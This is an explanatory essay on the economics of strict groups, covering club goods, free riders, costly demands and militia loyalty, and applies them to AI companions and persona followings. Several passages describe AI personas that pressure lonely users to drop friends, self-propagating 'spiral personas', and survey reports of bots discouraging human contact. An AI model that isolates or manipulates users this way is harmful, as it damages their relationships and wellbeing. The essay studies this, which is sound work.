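# How AI-driven communities could bundle real benefits with harmful commitments

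## What a bundle of benefits and commitments is, and where AI comes in

Many religious communities, communes and political movements give their members real benefits, such as friendship and help in hard times, and in return ask them to live by rules that outsiders find strange or even cruel. Members usually can't have the benefits without the rules. Economists and sociologists of religion have studied this arrangement for decades, largely to learn why groups with such demanding rules survive. AI systems now offer company and advice to millions of people, and some users have begun to form groups around them. This creates a new kind of case, in which a machine supplies much of the benefit or takes the leader's place in a group, or even in a pair.

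### A man who stayed

Yisroel grew up Hasidic in Brooklyn, married at eighteen, had five children and went to work in information technology. *Hidden Heretics* (Fader, 2020), an anthropologist's study of ultra-Orthodox Jews who lead double lives, describes how he then lost his faith by reading on the internet late at night. By 2012 he was secretly breaking the Sabbath, but he stayed in the community, kept his side curls and promised his wife, Rukhy, that he would go on practising in front of the children. Then a committee of self-appointed activists and rabbis learned that he had bought his twelve-year-old daughter a science book with a section on evolution. They wanted him to sign a contract giving up social media. They also threatened to expel the children from school and to tell his parents unless the couple saw a religious therapist who would report back to the committee. Expulsion would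 have counted against the children for years, including in matchmaking.

Yisroel's life came as a *bundle*, a package whose benefits a person can have only by accepting its commitments too. Much of what held him was family, but communities like his also provide material help. An anonymous Hasid, writing in The Doe's *I'm Living a Double Life in My Hasidic Jewish Community* (2024), describes a self-sufficient world with its own schools, businesses, medical services and welfare organisations. In another Orthodox community, described in Sapir's *Poverty and Jewish Community*, a rabbi who had helped one member with car repairs and medical bills offered money again when the man and his wife caught Covid.

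Economists use the term *club good* for a benefit that a group's members share and can keep from outsiders. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) models religion as a club good and applies the same reasoning to non-religious groups. *Religious extremism* (Iannaccone and Berman) counts spiritual goods as well as material ones. A lively worship service is a fair example, since the worshippers make it for one another.

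Club goods are vulnerable to *free riders*, who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. Berman (2009) explains that economists expect mutual aid in a large community to collapse because people shirk, and in most communes it does. The Amish, the Hutterites and ultra-Orthodox Jews are exceptions. Berman argues that they sustain mutual aid by choosing new members carefully and monitoring existing ones through sacrifices and prohibitions. These are *costly demands*, rules that make life outside the group harder or less rewarding, such as a dress code, a ban or a requirement to break with old friends. A *strict group* makes and enforces many such demands. In Iannaccone's model, this can leave members better off despite the burden of following them.

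A *harmful commitment* is something a member must do, believe or give up that damages the member or other people. A demand can be burdensome without being harmful. Side curls were a burden to Yisroel on the street but did him no damage. The secrecy in his case is harder to judge. Rukhy could tell nobody about her husband's doubts, not even her mother or the sisters who lived across the street. This hurt her, whether one blames the group's rules or the couple's choice to stay.

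An invented example illustrates two more terms. Dana, a single mother, belongs to a strict group whose members look after her children while she works and whose common fund pays $400 of her monthly rent. Her *outside option* is the best life she could have after leaving, say a better-paid job in the next town and a nursery that charges $1,000 a month. If the new salary covers both the nursery and the missing $400, she can replace the group's benefits, and they give her a reason to stay only if it doesn't. But suppose the group would also tell her friends of ten years to stop speaking to her. A higher salary couldn't replace those friendships, so losing them is an *exit cost*, which is what a person loses by leaving, beyond the benefits that she can replace elsewhere.

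By this measure, Yisroel's outside option was not hopeless, because he had a trade that outsiders pay for. Others have fewer options. Ynetnews reports that some secret non-believers in Israel's ultra-Orthodox sector fear losing their jobs there, and that many lack the schooling to find others. Some speak only Yiddish. Yisroel mostly faced exit cost, since leaving could cost him his marriage, his children's school places and his parents' good opinion. The anonymous writer in The Doe says that most people who left his community lost their children for good. This is one man's testimony rather than a count, but believing it can keep a father from leaving even if it is false.

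### Where the AI stands

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write in almost any voice. A *persona* is a stable character, often with a name, that such a model presents to a user. A company may design it, the user may write instructions for it, or it may develop over a long conversation without anyone planning it. A companion app is a product that mainly offers a persona to talk to. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) defines AI companions as "digital personas" that simulate social relationships, but the term is also used more loosely. The same report notes that the UK government planned to pilot a "GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion". Chatbot memory lets the persona persist between conversations. The model normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so software around it saves notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the text the model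 processes next time. To the user, it feels like talking to someone who knows them. The saved notes are usually stored on the company's servers.

"AI-driven community" could describe at least three arrangements, and the differences between them matter because the benefits come from different places.

In a human-led group that uses AI tools, people still cook the meals and lend the money. The leaders might use a chatbot to answer newcomers' questions at night, draft sermons, or flag members who have stopped turning up. "AI-driven" here means that software does part of the organising. Such a group has club goods and free riders like any other community, so the existing research should apply with few changes.

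When a following forms around an AI persona, its members treat the persona as a teacher or prophet and take guidance from it, as members of other groups do from a founder. *Spiral personas*, a mystical type widespread from spring 2025 that urges users to help awaken more like it, have drawn such followings. Here, "AI-driven" means that the AI supplies the message and perhaps the demands. The followers are a community if they know and help one another, but more like an audience if each talks alone to a separate copy and occasionally reads the same forum. Unlike members of a human sect, who hear their preacher together, each follower of a persona may have heard something slightly different from it in private.

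A private *dyad* is a lasting pair of one person and one AI persona, not a community. Everything the person gets from it is an *AI-supplied benefit*: companionship, advice, meaning or practical help that comes from the AI rather than from other members. Nobody can free-ride on other members' effort in a dyad, because there are no other members, so the economists' main reason for costly demands disappears. A dyad can still bundle benefits with harmful commitments, for example if a persona comforts a lonely man and, in the same conversations, pressures him to drop his remaining friends. The term "AI-driven" applies most literally here, though a company still decides how the product behaves and what it costs.

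People can move between these arrangements. Someone in a dyad may look for others with a similar persona and end up in a following. A human-led group could also give every member a chatbot that speaks in the founder's voice.

### How many people use AI for company or comfort

Nobody has a good count of dyads. Surveys count uses, which is looser, and the answers swing widely with the question.

The most careful recent figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. About half of American adults used no chatbot. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of all adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is roughly one chatbot user in five. Another use, companionship, is reported by 4% of adults,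 or something like ten million people, compared with 42% for looking up information. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, one in five get emotional support from them, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

A May 2026 survey by Elon University, the basis of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), produced a much higher figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from the definition, which covered anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of the seven was amusing or entertaining oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 38% had asked it for advice on personal matters. Those shares amount to about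 5% and 10% of all American adult internet users, very close to Pew's 4% and 10% for similar uses.

The Elon figures are more useful as a measure of attachment within that broad group. Thirty-one per cent considered the AI a friend, 19% had given it a name, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters (36% would not miss it at all). One respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that the AI "has learned me". Most of this seems to happen outside dedicated companion apps, since 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Six per cent said that their bot at times discouraged them from talking with other people, which is the nearest thing in these surveys to a demand for a harmful commitment. That figure is based on respondents' own impressions and doesn't show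 whether anyone complied.

Younger people report using AI as a companion more often. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, while around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, users most often rated their relationship with AI as middling, though almost half of Australian users rated theirs "high quality", compared with only 12% of Polish users. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

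All of these figures describe individuals and their chatbots, so they put a rough upper limit on the number of dyads but don't measure how many people belong to a following.

### The quarrel over the word "cult"

Journalists tend to call a group like this a "cult", a word that scholars of religion mostly avoid. Some scholars have used it for groups with distinctive beliefs and high commitment, but in popular use it suggests an authoritarian group that practises mind control, as The Conversation's *What is a cult?* points out. People arguing about cults often don't realize that they mean different things by the word. LSE's *The C Word* (2024) reports that scholars have not agreed on a meaning, and recommends asking whether a speaker means a controlling environment, odd beliefs, a deceitful leader, or merely a theology the speaker dislikes.

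The other objection is that the word can be used to harm people. The sociologist James T. Richardson, whom *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* quotes under the name Robinson, argued in 1993 that scholarly use of "cult" helps those who use it as a "social weapon" against new and exotic religions. (Iannaccone had used the word in the title of his paper a year earlier.) Researchers who try to understand such groups can become targets too. Moore, in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, mentions that a web search for her name with "cult apologist" brings up several entries. She also recalls that parts of the anti-cult movement once resorted to kidnapping to make people give up their religion.

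This dispute is ongoing and has legal stakes. Thompson and Doherty (2025), two scholars of religion and law, told a parliamentary inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria that its language about cults was "empirically invalid". The definition in the inquiry's guidance note starts from "great or excessive devotion" to a person, idea or thing, which would also describe many monks. Thompson and Doherty also objected to extending "coercive control", a concept from domestic abuse law, to religious groups.

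The word "cult" sometimes helps people who have left abusive groups make sense of what happened, and telling them that it is unscholarly doesn't help them much. There is also some evidence that members mean something fairly definite by it. Clearer Thinking, which publishes self-assessment tools, lets users rate a group on fifteen traits and then say how much of a cult it is. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports on answers from 1,528 people, with the analysis restricted to current and former members of the groups in question. The best single predictor of a high cult rating was that the group discouraged members from seeking outside information. When all the traits were included in one regression, pressure to conform was the strongest predictor. Unusual predictions about the future were the weakest single predictor (a correlation of 0.36), followed by unusual practices (0.41).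 This is weak evidence, because the users were self-selected and gave their overall rating only after answering fifteen questions that may well have influenced it. Still, it suggests that people who have been inside such groups give more weight to control than to strangeness when they judge whether a group is a cult.

It is simpler to ask what members get, what they must do for it, and what happens to them if they leave. These questions apply to a Hasidic court, a political sect or a man alone with his phone, whereas "cult" fits the last of these badly because there is no group. They also leave open whether the arrangement is harmful. Armies make heavy demands and punish desertion, and some professions do the same in a milder way. In the Clearer Thinking data, expectations of sacrifice ranked only in the middle or lower among the predictors, and Travis M. guesses that this is because many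 jobs and hobbies involve sacrifice too. Since heavy demands don't prove harm, one has to look at what the particular commitment does to people and whether they could refuse it and keep the rest of the bundle.

The question is when real benefits hold people to harmful commitments, and whether AI makes this more likely. AI could plausibly make it more or less likely. Yisroel found his doubts, and later his double-life friends, through a computer. A patient chatbot that answers forbidden questions and helps with job applications might considerably improve the life someone like him could have if he left. But a quarter of the Elon group would miss their AI a lot, and for a person with few other friends, that attachment could itself become too hard to give up.

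## How costly demands can make a group stronger

In the summer of 1967, college students from across the United States moved into the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco, where they gave away food, clothing and medical care. They came back the following year, along with people who had no interest in the movement's ideals and wanted the free food and rent. The movement fell apart. Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, uses the episode to introduce the economics of religion. The story is surely too tidy as history, but it illustrates how free riders damage a group by using up what others provide and spreading their indifference.

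A swimming club can charge a fee, but religious groups and communes often can't. Nobody can measure how sincerely someone prays, many believers think it wrong to put a price on worship, and a church that hopes to convert strangers can hardly turn them away. Laurence Iannaccone, the economist who modelled religion as a club good, argued that rules anyone can see being followed, such as wearing a particular hat, can serve the same purpose as a fee.

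### Why everyone gives too little

In Iannaccone's model, a member's satisfaction depends on what she does outside the group, on how much she takes part in it, and on how much the other members take part on average. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, sets this out in two formulas:

U = (a·S^β + b·K^β)^(1/β)

K = R^α · Q^(1−α)

Here U is her satisfaction and S is what she enjoys outside the group. K is what she gets from the group, which depends on her own participation, R, and on the average participation of the others, Q. The constants a and b measure how much she cares about S and K, β measures how readily one can make up for the other, and α measures how much K depends on her own participation. Because K multiplies her participation by everyone else's, even an eager member gets little from the group if the others participate little.

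When a worshipper sings louder or attends more often, the others benefit, but she has no selfish reason to consider that benefit when she decides how much to take part. The others reason the same way, so everyone takes part less than they would all like. Iannaccone calls this spillover "participatory crowding", though enthusiastic worshippers improve a service for each other, unlike swimmers in a pool that has become too full.

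### Ten hours to spend

In an example with simpler arithmetic that shows what a rule can do, each person has ten hours. An hour spent outside the group is worth 5 to that person. An hour given to the group is worth 3 to the giver, and each member also gains 4 times the average number of hours that members give.

If everyone gave all ten hours, each would get 30 from their own participation and 40 from the average, or 70 altogether. Left to themselves, they won't. In a group of a hundred, one more hour from Anna raises the average by a hundredth of an hour, which brings her 0.04. Her choice is between 5 outside and 3.04 inside, so she spends all ten hours outside. Everyone else does the same, the average is zero, and each of them gets 50. This happens in any group of three or more. (In a pair, enough of the benefit returns to the giver to make the two choices exactly equal.)

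Now the group adopts a rule that cuts the value of a member's outside hour from 5 to 2, such as a ban on films and restaurants or a style of dress that makes outsiders keep their distance. No one gains the 3 that is lost. But an hour in the group is now the better choice, so every member gives the group all ten hours and gets 70. Economists call this *substitution*, because the rule shifts effort from outside life into the group. Since the members in this example no longer spend any time outside, the lower value of an outside hour never affects what they get.

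Ben's outside hours are worth 9 each. If a group's members contributed freely without any rule, Ben could join, contribute nothing and get 130, with 90 coming from his own hours and 40 from other people's efforts. The rule would cut the value of his outside hours to 2 each, as it does for other members, so the best he could do as a member would be to contribute like everyone else and get 70. He stays out and keeps his 90. This is *screening*, the effect by which costly demands keep out people who would contribute little. Even a hardworking person would stay out if he had as good a life elsewhere as Ben does, so a strict group tends to collect people who don't have one.

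A rule that is too weak leaves members worse off than no rule. If it cut the value of an outside hour to 4, that hour would still be worth more to a member than the 3 from a group hour, so nobody would contribute and each member would get 40 instead of 50. Makowsky points out that this is a general property of Iannaccone's original model. As demands rise from zero, members' satisfaction falls to a minimum and then climbs, so the best policy in the model is always either no sacrifice or total sacrifice.

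Members of most churches give far less than this. Makowsky used a 2005 Baylor University survey to estimate what share of their potential income Americans devoted to their congregations, including the value of their time. The mean was 3.56%. Methodists and Lutherans gave about 5%. The Nazarenes, a strict Protestant denomination, gave the most, but still less than 20%.

Makowsky fixes this problem by letting wages differ. In a computer simulation, people with low wages give their group more time and people with high wages give it more money. Stricter rules draw more time out of members, but they also lower earnings and drive away the well paid. A moderate group can therefore do best by keeping both low-paid and high-paid members. Its members free-ride a little on lower-paid neighbours, and they stay because a stricter group would demand more of them.

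### When a group becomes too strict

Few people can live entirely inside a group, which limits how strict it can be. Suppose everyone in the ten-hour example has to spend three hours earning a living. If each outside hour is worth 2, each member gets 6 from work and 49 from the seven group hours (21 directly and 28 from the average). The total of 55 is still more than the 50 they would get outside the group. If the leaders then ban every trade that pays decently, so that the working hours become worthless, each member gets only 49 and would be better off leaving.

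Better prospects elsewhere can have the same effect without any new rule. Once an hour outside the group is worth more than 7, even full-time members, who get 70, gain nothing by belonging. Carvalho and the economist Mark Koyama worked out when a group should relax its demands as its members' prospects improve. When wages are low, a group does best by demanding time, which means strict rules, but when wages are high, it does better to let members mix with the outside world and donate part of their earnings. They interpret the history of European Jews in the nineteenth century this way. When states lifted legal restrictions on Jews, a liberal Reform movement grew up in Germany, while in Eastern Europe ultra-Orthodoxy emerged, stricter and more closed than traditional Judaism had been.

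How strict a group becomes also depends on whether its leader has rivals. Members of the full-time group are 20 better off than they would be outside, and a leader without rivals could add demands that used up almost all of that gain before anyone had a reason to leave. In Carvalho and Sacks's model in *Economics of Religious Communities*, a religious monopolist can push members to the point where they barely prefer staying, whereas competing leaders bid strictness down towards the level that is best for members. The model also shows that as opportunities outside the group improve, the leader at first relaxes the rules to keep the less committed. Eventually this is no longer worthwhile, and the leader tightens the rules again and lets the moderates go.

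Costly demands benefit members only if the group produces something that depends on everyone's effort, the rules are strict enough to change behaviour, and the leaders do not keep the whole gain.

### Comparing denominations

Iannaccone's 1994 article *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* applied the argument to American denominations. Dean Kelley, of the National Council of Churches, had wanted that title for a book two decades earlier. His publisher insisted on *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing*, according to Mathisen in *Tell Me Again*, and the change did some harm because it drew the debate towards growth. Iannaccone found that members of stricter churches gave more on average and that giving was more even, with fewer people relying on a handful of generous donors, as one would expect if strict rules keep out free riders.

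McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, gives a version of the comparison based on 1987 to 1989 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

| | Six stricter denominations (581 people) | Six less strict denominations (560 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly giving | $839 | $473 |
| Average share of income given | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Skewness of that share (higher means a few people give far more than the rest) | 3.3 | 13.8 |

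In 1988 the survey's respondents also graded how well their church met their spiritual needs. On a scale where an A counts as 4, members of the stricter churches gave an average grade of 3.19, and members of the other churches gave 2.82.

The averages conceal large differences between denominations. Mormons gave $1,713 a year, but Jehovah's Witnesses gave only $304, far less than the Presbyterians' $722. Witnesses do give a lot of time, which the dollar figures don't include. A bigger problem is that 375 of the 581 people in the stricter column were Southern Baptists, whom McBride classifies as a step below "strict", and their giving in dollars was more skewed than in any of the less strict denominations. Some of the other samples are tiny, with 16 Nazarenes and 11 Unitarians. Using donations as the measure is also somewhat circular, because a church that tells its members to tithe is making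 a costly demand, and their tithes then count as evidence that costly demands work.

McBride's main objection to the theory is that strict churches have many free riders and even seek them out. Nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses go out preaching each month, and a similar number of people attend meetings without doing so. A Mormon bishop who knows that someone contributes little will still arrange home visits and offers of friendship for that person, which take up other members' time. McBride argues that commitment grows with exposure. Churches can't find members who are already committed, so they let newcomers take more than they give for a while, as an investment. Costly demands then screen out people who would *remain* free riders. The Amish and the Hasidim screen most strictly, accepting only their own children as free riders.

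### A test in the laboratory

The survey evidence cannot rule out the possibility that some people simply like sacrifice, or like being the kind of person who makes sacrifices, and join groups that ask for it. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tried to exclude this explanation by removing everything religious. They put students at George Mason University into anonymous groups of four and gave each student ten tokens. Each token a student kept paid that student 1 experimental dollar. Each token given to the group paid 0.40 to each of the four members, or 1.60 in total. A student earned the most by keeping every token, but the group earned the most if everyone gave all of theirs.

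The experimenters then let each student choose a lower payment for kept tokens, from 0.95 down to 0.55. They grouped students who had made similar choices and applied the group's average to all four members. Nobody received the money they gave up this way. Even at 0.55, a kept token still paid its owner more than the 0.40 from a token given away, so free riding remained the selfish choice in every group. This is a harder test than the ten-hour example, where the rule makes contributing in each member's own interest. Here the lower payment could work only by bringing together people who were willing to give, or by reducing what they lost by giving.

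The cost screened out free riders rather well. Sixty of the 120 students had first played the ordinary game, so the experimenters could identify the free riders among them before anyone chose a group. None of these 12 free riders then chose a reduced payment. Of the 25 "conditional cooperators", people who give more when others do, 56% chose one. Among all 120 students, free riders made up 9% of the members of groups with a cost and 41% of the members of groups without one.

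Aimone and colleagues ran further sessions to separate screening from substitution. They assigned 40 students to groups at random, so nobody could screen others out. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed, out of ten.

| Payment for a kept token | Chosen groups, first round | Random groups, first round | Chosen groups, later round | Random groups, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
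| Low (high cost) | 7.0 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Middling | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 (lowest cost) | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

People who had chosen a costly group gave much more than people the experimenters had assigned to one, which is good evidence of screening. The evidence for substitution is less clear. In the first round, the randomly assigned students gave about as much whether or not keeping tokens was costly, and a gap appeared only in the later round. Each cell for the random groups has only 12 or 16 people, so these results are tentative. In a blog post about the published paper, Aimone and colleagues report contributions of around 85%, 35% and 15% for the most, moderately and least costly groups.

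Members' average earnings rose only slightly with the level of sacrifice, and a free rider who joined a high-sacrifice group came out ahead about half the time. The experiment showed that a pointless sacrifice can sort strangers by their willingness to cooperate. Because it lasted only an afternoon, it didn't show whether such sacrifices can hold a community together for decades.

### Communes that lasted and communes that didn't

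Researchers can measure how long communes last because they have a founding date and, usually, an end. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the taboos and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes made more demands than secular ones and lasted far longer. Religious communes that demanded more also tended to outlast other religious communes, but extra demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes survived.

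Nothing in the ten-hour example is religious, so by Iannaccone's reasoning a ban on tobacco should have helped an atheist commune as much as a religious one. Perhaps a rule binds people over the years only if they believe it means something. The laboratory result doesn't contradict this, since nobody in the experiment had to keep a rule for longer than the session.

A study of modern communes gives the theory less support. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, traced 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes survived more often than others, 86% against 78%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Three of their measures resemble costly demands, but none had a significant effect on survival. These were a fee for joining,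 shared income and a rural location, which takes members away from ordinary jobs and friends. Older and larger communes were more likely to survive, as were those that owned their land, which raised the odds about two and a half times.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that any costly demand strengthens a group. It is weaker evidence about strict groups, because the directory contained few of them. The directory left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, refused groups that stop members from leaving, and included vegetarians sharing a city loft. A joining fee is also a poor proxy for the kind of demand Iannaccone had in mind. A member pays the fee once and the group keeps the money, whereas a strange haircut makes life outside the group worse every day. The main analysis could use only 233 communes, too few to detect a modest effect over five years.

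### Cause and effect

The sociologist Gerald Marwell answered Iannaccone's article in 1996 with a comment titled *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. The evidence above only partly answers the two complaints in that title. Whether strict churches are strong depends on how strength is measured, as the Witnesses' small donations show. A correlation between strictness and commitment also doesn't establish which causes the other.

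The causation could easily run the other way, with stronger groups adopting stricter demands. A very devout congregation can vote for rules that a lukewarm one would never accept. In the commune data, a settlement that lasted sixty years had far more time to add taboos than one that collapsed after eighteen months. Family and region complicate things further, because many people are born into a strict church and never chose it.

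Iannaccone replied to Marwell in print the same year, but the experiment he later helped to run is a better reply. In that experiment, the costs came before the contributions, and random assignment showed how much of the difference came from who had joined. Self-selection is also less damaging to this theory than to most, because screening is self-selection. If devout people join strict churches and the half-hearted stay out, the rules have had one of the two effects Iannaccone described. The surveys don't settle whether the rules also have the other effect, which is to make the same person give more.

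### Births instead of converts

Kelley had argued in 1972 that strict churches were growing because people wanted what they offered. In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde replied that the members of conservative churches had simply had more children. As Mathisen reports, they simulated the make-up of American Protestantism for people born from 1900 to 1973, and differences in fertility alone accounted for 76% of the shift from mainline to conservative denominations. Conversion from mainline to conservative churches had barely changed and explained 4%. A drop in movement the other way explained 36%, since fewer conservatives were joining mainline churches as they rose in the world. (The percentages come from separate simulations, so they needn't add up to 100.)

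Sociologists whom Mathisen consulted admired the method but had reservations about the figure of 76%. Alvaro Nieves and Brad Wilcox both thought that social class might explain some of the apparent effect of births. Even taken at face value, the result is stronger evidence against the title Kelley's publisher chose than against Iannaccone's model, which concerns how much members contribute and what they get in return. A group can be strict, generous to its members and entirely dependent on its own children for growth, as the Amish are. The drop in departures could mean that conservative churches had become better at keeping members, or just that Episcopalians had lost some of their social prestige.

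Births can't explain all the church growth outside the United States either. The economists Hanson and Xiang report that the share of Latin Americans in nontraditional churches, including Pentecostal ones, rose from 8% in 1970 to 18% in 2005. For births alone to produce that rise, those churches would have had to grow about 2.6% a year faster than the rest of the population for 35 years. Most of the rise must have come from conversion, though this doesn't prove that converts joined because the churches were strict.

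### Other uses for a costly rule

Carvalho lists six functions of costly demands, of which screening and substitution are the best established. He treats all six as cases of the "second best", an old idea in economics. When a system has several inefficiencies, removing one can make the whole system worse, because it may have been limiting another. For example, abolishing a sect's dress code might cause its mutual aid to collapse a few years later.

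Burdensome membership requirements can also help similar people stay together. People like the company of others who share their language, tastes or sense of humour, even when these have no bearing on how much anyone contributes. If a minority forms a small club, it suffers less from free riding than a large one would and so provides better benefits. Those benefits attract outsiders from the majority, and the club soon loses its character. A burdensome requirement deters these outsiders because they care less about the company. In Carvalho's model, the rarer the type of person the club is for, the more burdensome the requirement has to be. Clubs can require strange beliefs for this purpose, since some people find them much easier to entertain than others do.

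Costly demands can also commit members to the community's standards where it can't watch them. Carvalho's example is the veil. Anthropologists saw almost no veiling in public in Cairo in 1970, but by 2000 around 80% of women there covered their heads, and educated working women had led the change. A woman in a headscarf can't easily go into a bar, and people at home know this, so she can take a job across the city without losing her reputation. On this account, the veil helped women go out into the wider world as long as employers tolerated it, and a ban could keep some of them at home.

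The function Carvalho calls esteem maintenance is the least convincing explanation for costly demands. People whose lives have fallen short of their expectations can use religion to lower those expectations, or to compare themselves with others on something besides money. He and Christine Binzel apply this to educated Egyptians in the 1980s, whose degrees no longer led to government jobs. This may well explain why they became more religious, but an undemanding religion could also have consoled them.

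Cultural transmission, the last on the list, answers an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan in *The Debate*. He says that Iannaccone's theory of group membership would fit fraternities and chess clubs just as well, and that it ignores doctrine, the most obvious feature of religions. Carvalho brings doctrine in by treating belief itself as a club good. In his model, a member who wants to hold an unusual belief spends a share of her time, x, on prayer and study, and acquires the belief with probability x. She then meets another member at random and adopts whatever that person believes. Her own effort therefore does little for her unless the others also make an effort, and each member is tempted to leave the studying to them. Without a minimum requirement, nobody studies and the belief dies out. The group also has to keep members away from outsiders, whose ordinary beliefs they would otherwise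 pick up.

People can pick up mainstream beliefs from school or television without giving anything in return, so a church whose teachings are close to the mainstream can't demand much of its members. A group can demand far more if its members strongly dislike mainstream beliefs. Carvalho suggests that this is why groups with apocalyptic doctrines can be so strict and so good at acting together, including at violence, as in Berman's work on religious militias.

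## How real benefits hold people to harmful commitments

Belonging to a congregation seems to make people happier, largely because of the friends they have there. Lim and Putnam (2010), in *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction*, used a survey of about 3,100 American adults in 2006 and about 1,900 of the same people a year later. Among people who attended services weekly and had three to five close friends in the congregation, 33% rated their life satisfaction 10 out of 10. Among weekly attenders with no close friends there, only 19% did, the same share as among people who never attended.

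Private faith seemed to add little beyond attendance and friendship. But the friendships helped only people with a strong religious identity, so an ordinary social club may not provide the same benefit. Surveying the same people twice gives stronger evidence than a single survey would, though it can't rule out that contented people make friends more easily.

Strict groups also give their members practical help. In *Of Credence and Collective Action*, Gill mentions benevolence funds for members who fall on hard times, and argues that the churches with the strictest rules are also very good at helping their own. He thinks such help makes a church's teaching easier to believe. Salvation is what economists call a credence good, one whose quality buyers have to take on trust. Nobody can check a promise of salvation before death. Good works are one way to earn that trust. Early Christians nursed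 the sick during plagues while their pagan neighbours fled, and they won converts among the people they nursed.

A man whose congregation has paid his rent has good reason to think its members are kind. He may then also believe what they tell him about vaccines, or about his brother who left the congregation, although paying his rent doesn't show that they know anything about either.

Violent groups can also be generous. Before Sheikh Ahmed Yassin founded Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist organisation, he built a network of clinics, schools, drug treatment centres and sports clubs in Gaza. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, report that humanitarian agencies often distributed aid through the Palestinian Muslim Brotherhood, the movement from which Hamas grew, because it was so efficient and honest. They argue that such help is part of what makes some violent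 groups so dangerous.

### The price of a betrayal

One lazy member does little damage to most mutual aid, but a single informer can ruin a secret or dangerous task for everyone. Berman (2009), in *Radical, Religious, and Violent*, names leaks and defection as the biggest threats to terrorist organisations. He argues that the screening and monitoring that sustain mutual aid also make it much easier to stop fighters from defecting.

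Berman and Laitin explain the problem with a smuggling road. A militia puts one member at each of N checkpoints, and a convoy becomes more valuable as it travels, until it is worth B at the last one. If everyone is loyal, the convoy arrives and the members share B equally. Any of them could instead rob it, keep everything and leave. With prices left out, a member stays loyal as long as

U(B/N, 1, G + C) ≥ U(B + w, 0, G)

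U is again the member's satisfaction, which here depends on money, on whether he does his religious duty (1 if he does, 0 if he doesn't) and on the services he can use. A traitor gets the whole of B instead of a share, plus w, the wage he can earn outside. He loses the satisfaction of doing his duty and access to C, the group's club goods. G stands for services open to everyone, such as public clinics. He has G whether or not he betrays the group, so it gives him no reason to be loyal.

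The ten-hour example gives a simpler version. Anna's membership is worth 70 to her and life outside is worth 50, so anyone who wants her to betray the group has to offer more than 20. If a better job raises her outside option by 15, to 65, anything over 5 will do. If the group opens a clinic that is worth another 10 to her, and her outside option is still 50, the price rises to more than 30. (This ignores her conscience, her affection for the others and her fear of what they might do to her, all of which would raise the price further.)

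A government will pay more to prevent a task that would do more damage. A group whose members would each need a payment of 30 to betray it can therefore attempt tasks that would be too risky for a group whose members would each need only 20. By raising the payment needed, the clinic increases the group's capacity for violence, even if its doctors provide only routine care and don't know what the fighters are planning.

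Screening matters more for a group with dangerous plans than for ordinary mutual aid. Ben would contribute as much as anyone under the rules, but his life outside is worth 90, so he would gain nothing by staying loyal and would sell the group's secrets for very little. Such a group needs rules that people like Ben won't accept.

Berman and Laitin use this reasoning to explain the rise of the Taliban. In the autumn of 1994 a few hundred seminary students freed a convoy that warlords had stopped near Kandahar, then took the city largely by bribing its commanders to surrender. Within three months they held 12 of Afghanistan's 31 provinces. Many of their recruits had spent years in religious schools that taught few skills an employer would pay for. Berman and Laitin argue that this made the recruits harder to bribe than the veteran fighters they defeated, either because only people with poor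 prospects would accept such an education or because the education itself ruined their prospects. However, they couldn't confirm that young refugees had better alternatives. Pakistan also backed the Taliban, although an earlier commander it backed had failed to take Kabul.

### When generosity brings stricter rules

In the model, a group with more to give can ask for more in return. Suppose a foreign donor gives every member something worth 25, which raises the value of membership to 95. Ben now wants to join, but he would gain only 5, so he is still easy to bribe. To keep him out, the group has to add a new sacrifice that lowers the value of membership by more than 5 for everyone, including Anna, who was never easy to bribe. If the gift attracts enough people like Ben, the extra sacrifice can exceed the gift and leave members worse off than before.

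Berman's earlier work on ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel found that as subsidies to the community grew over two decades, men's time in full-time religious study rose by more than ten years and the average number of children per woman rose by more than one. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the families wanted. Berman and Laitin cite an account of Islamists in Chechnya who, during the war, used foreign money to pay new converts $1,000 and their families $100 a month. The Islamists required converts to pray, wear new clothes and break completely with their families.

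### Deaths per attack

If social services make fighters more loyal, groups that provide social services should be able to carry out deadlier attacks. Berman and Laitin tested this on international attacks in Israel and Lebanon from 1968 to 2006, counting groups that were still active and had at least ten attacks on record. They used another institute's descriptions to identify which groups provided these services.

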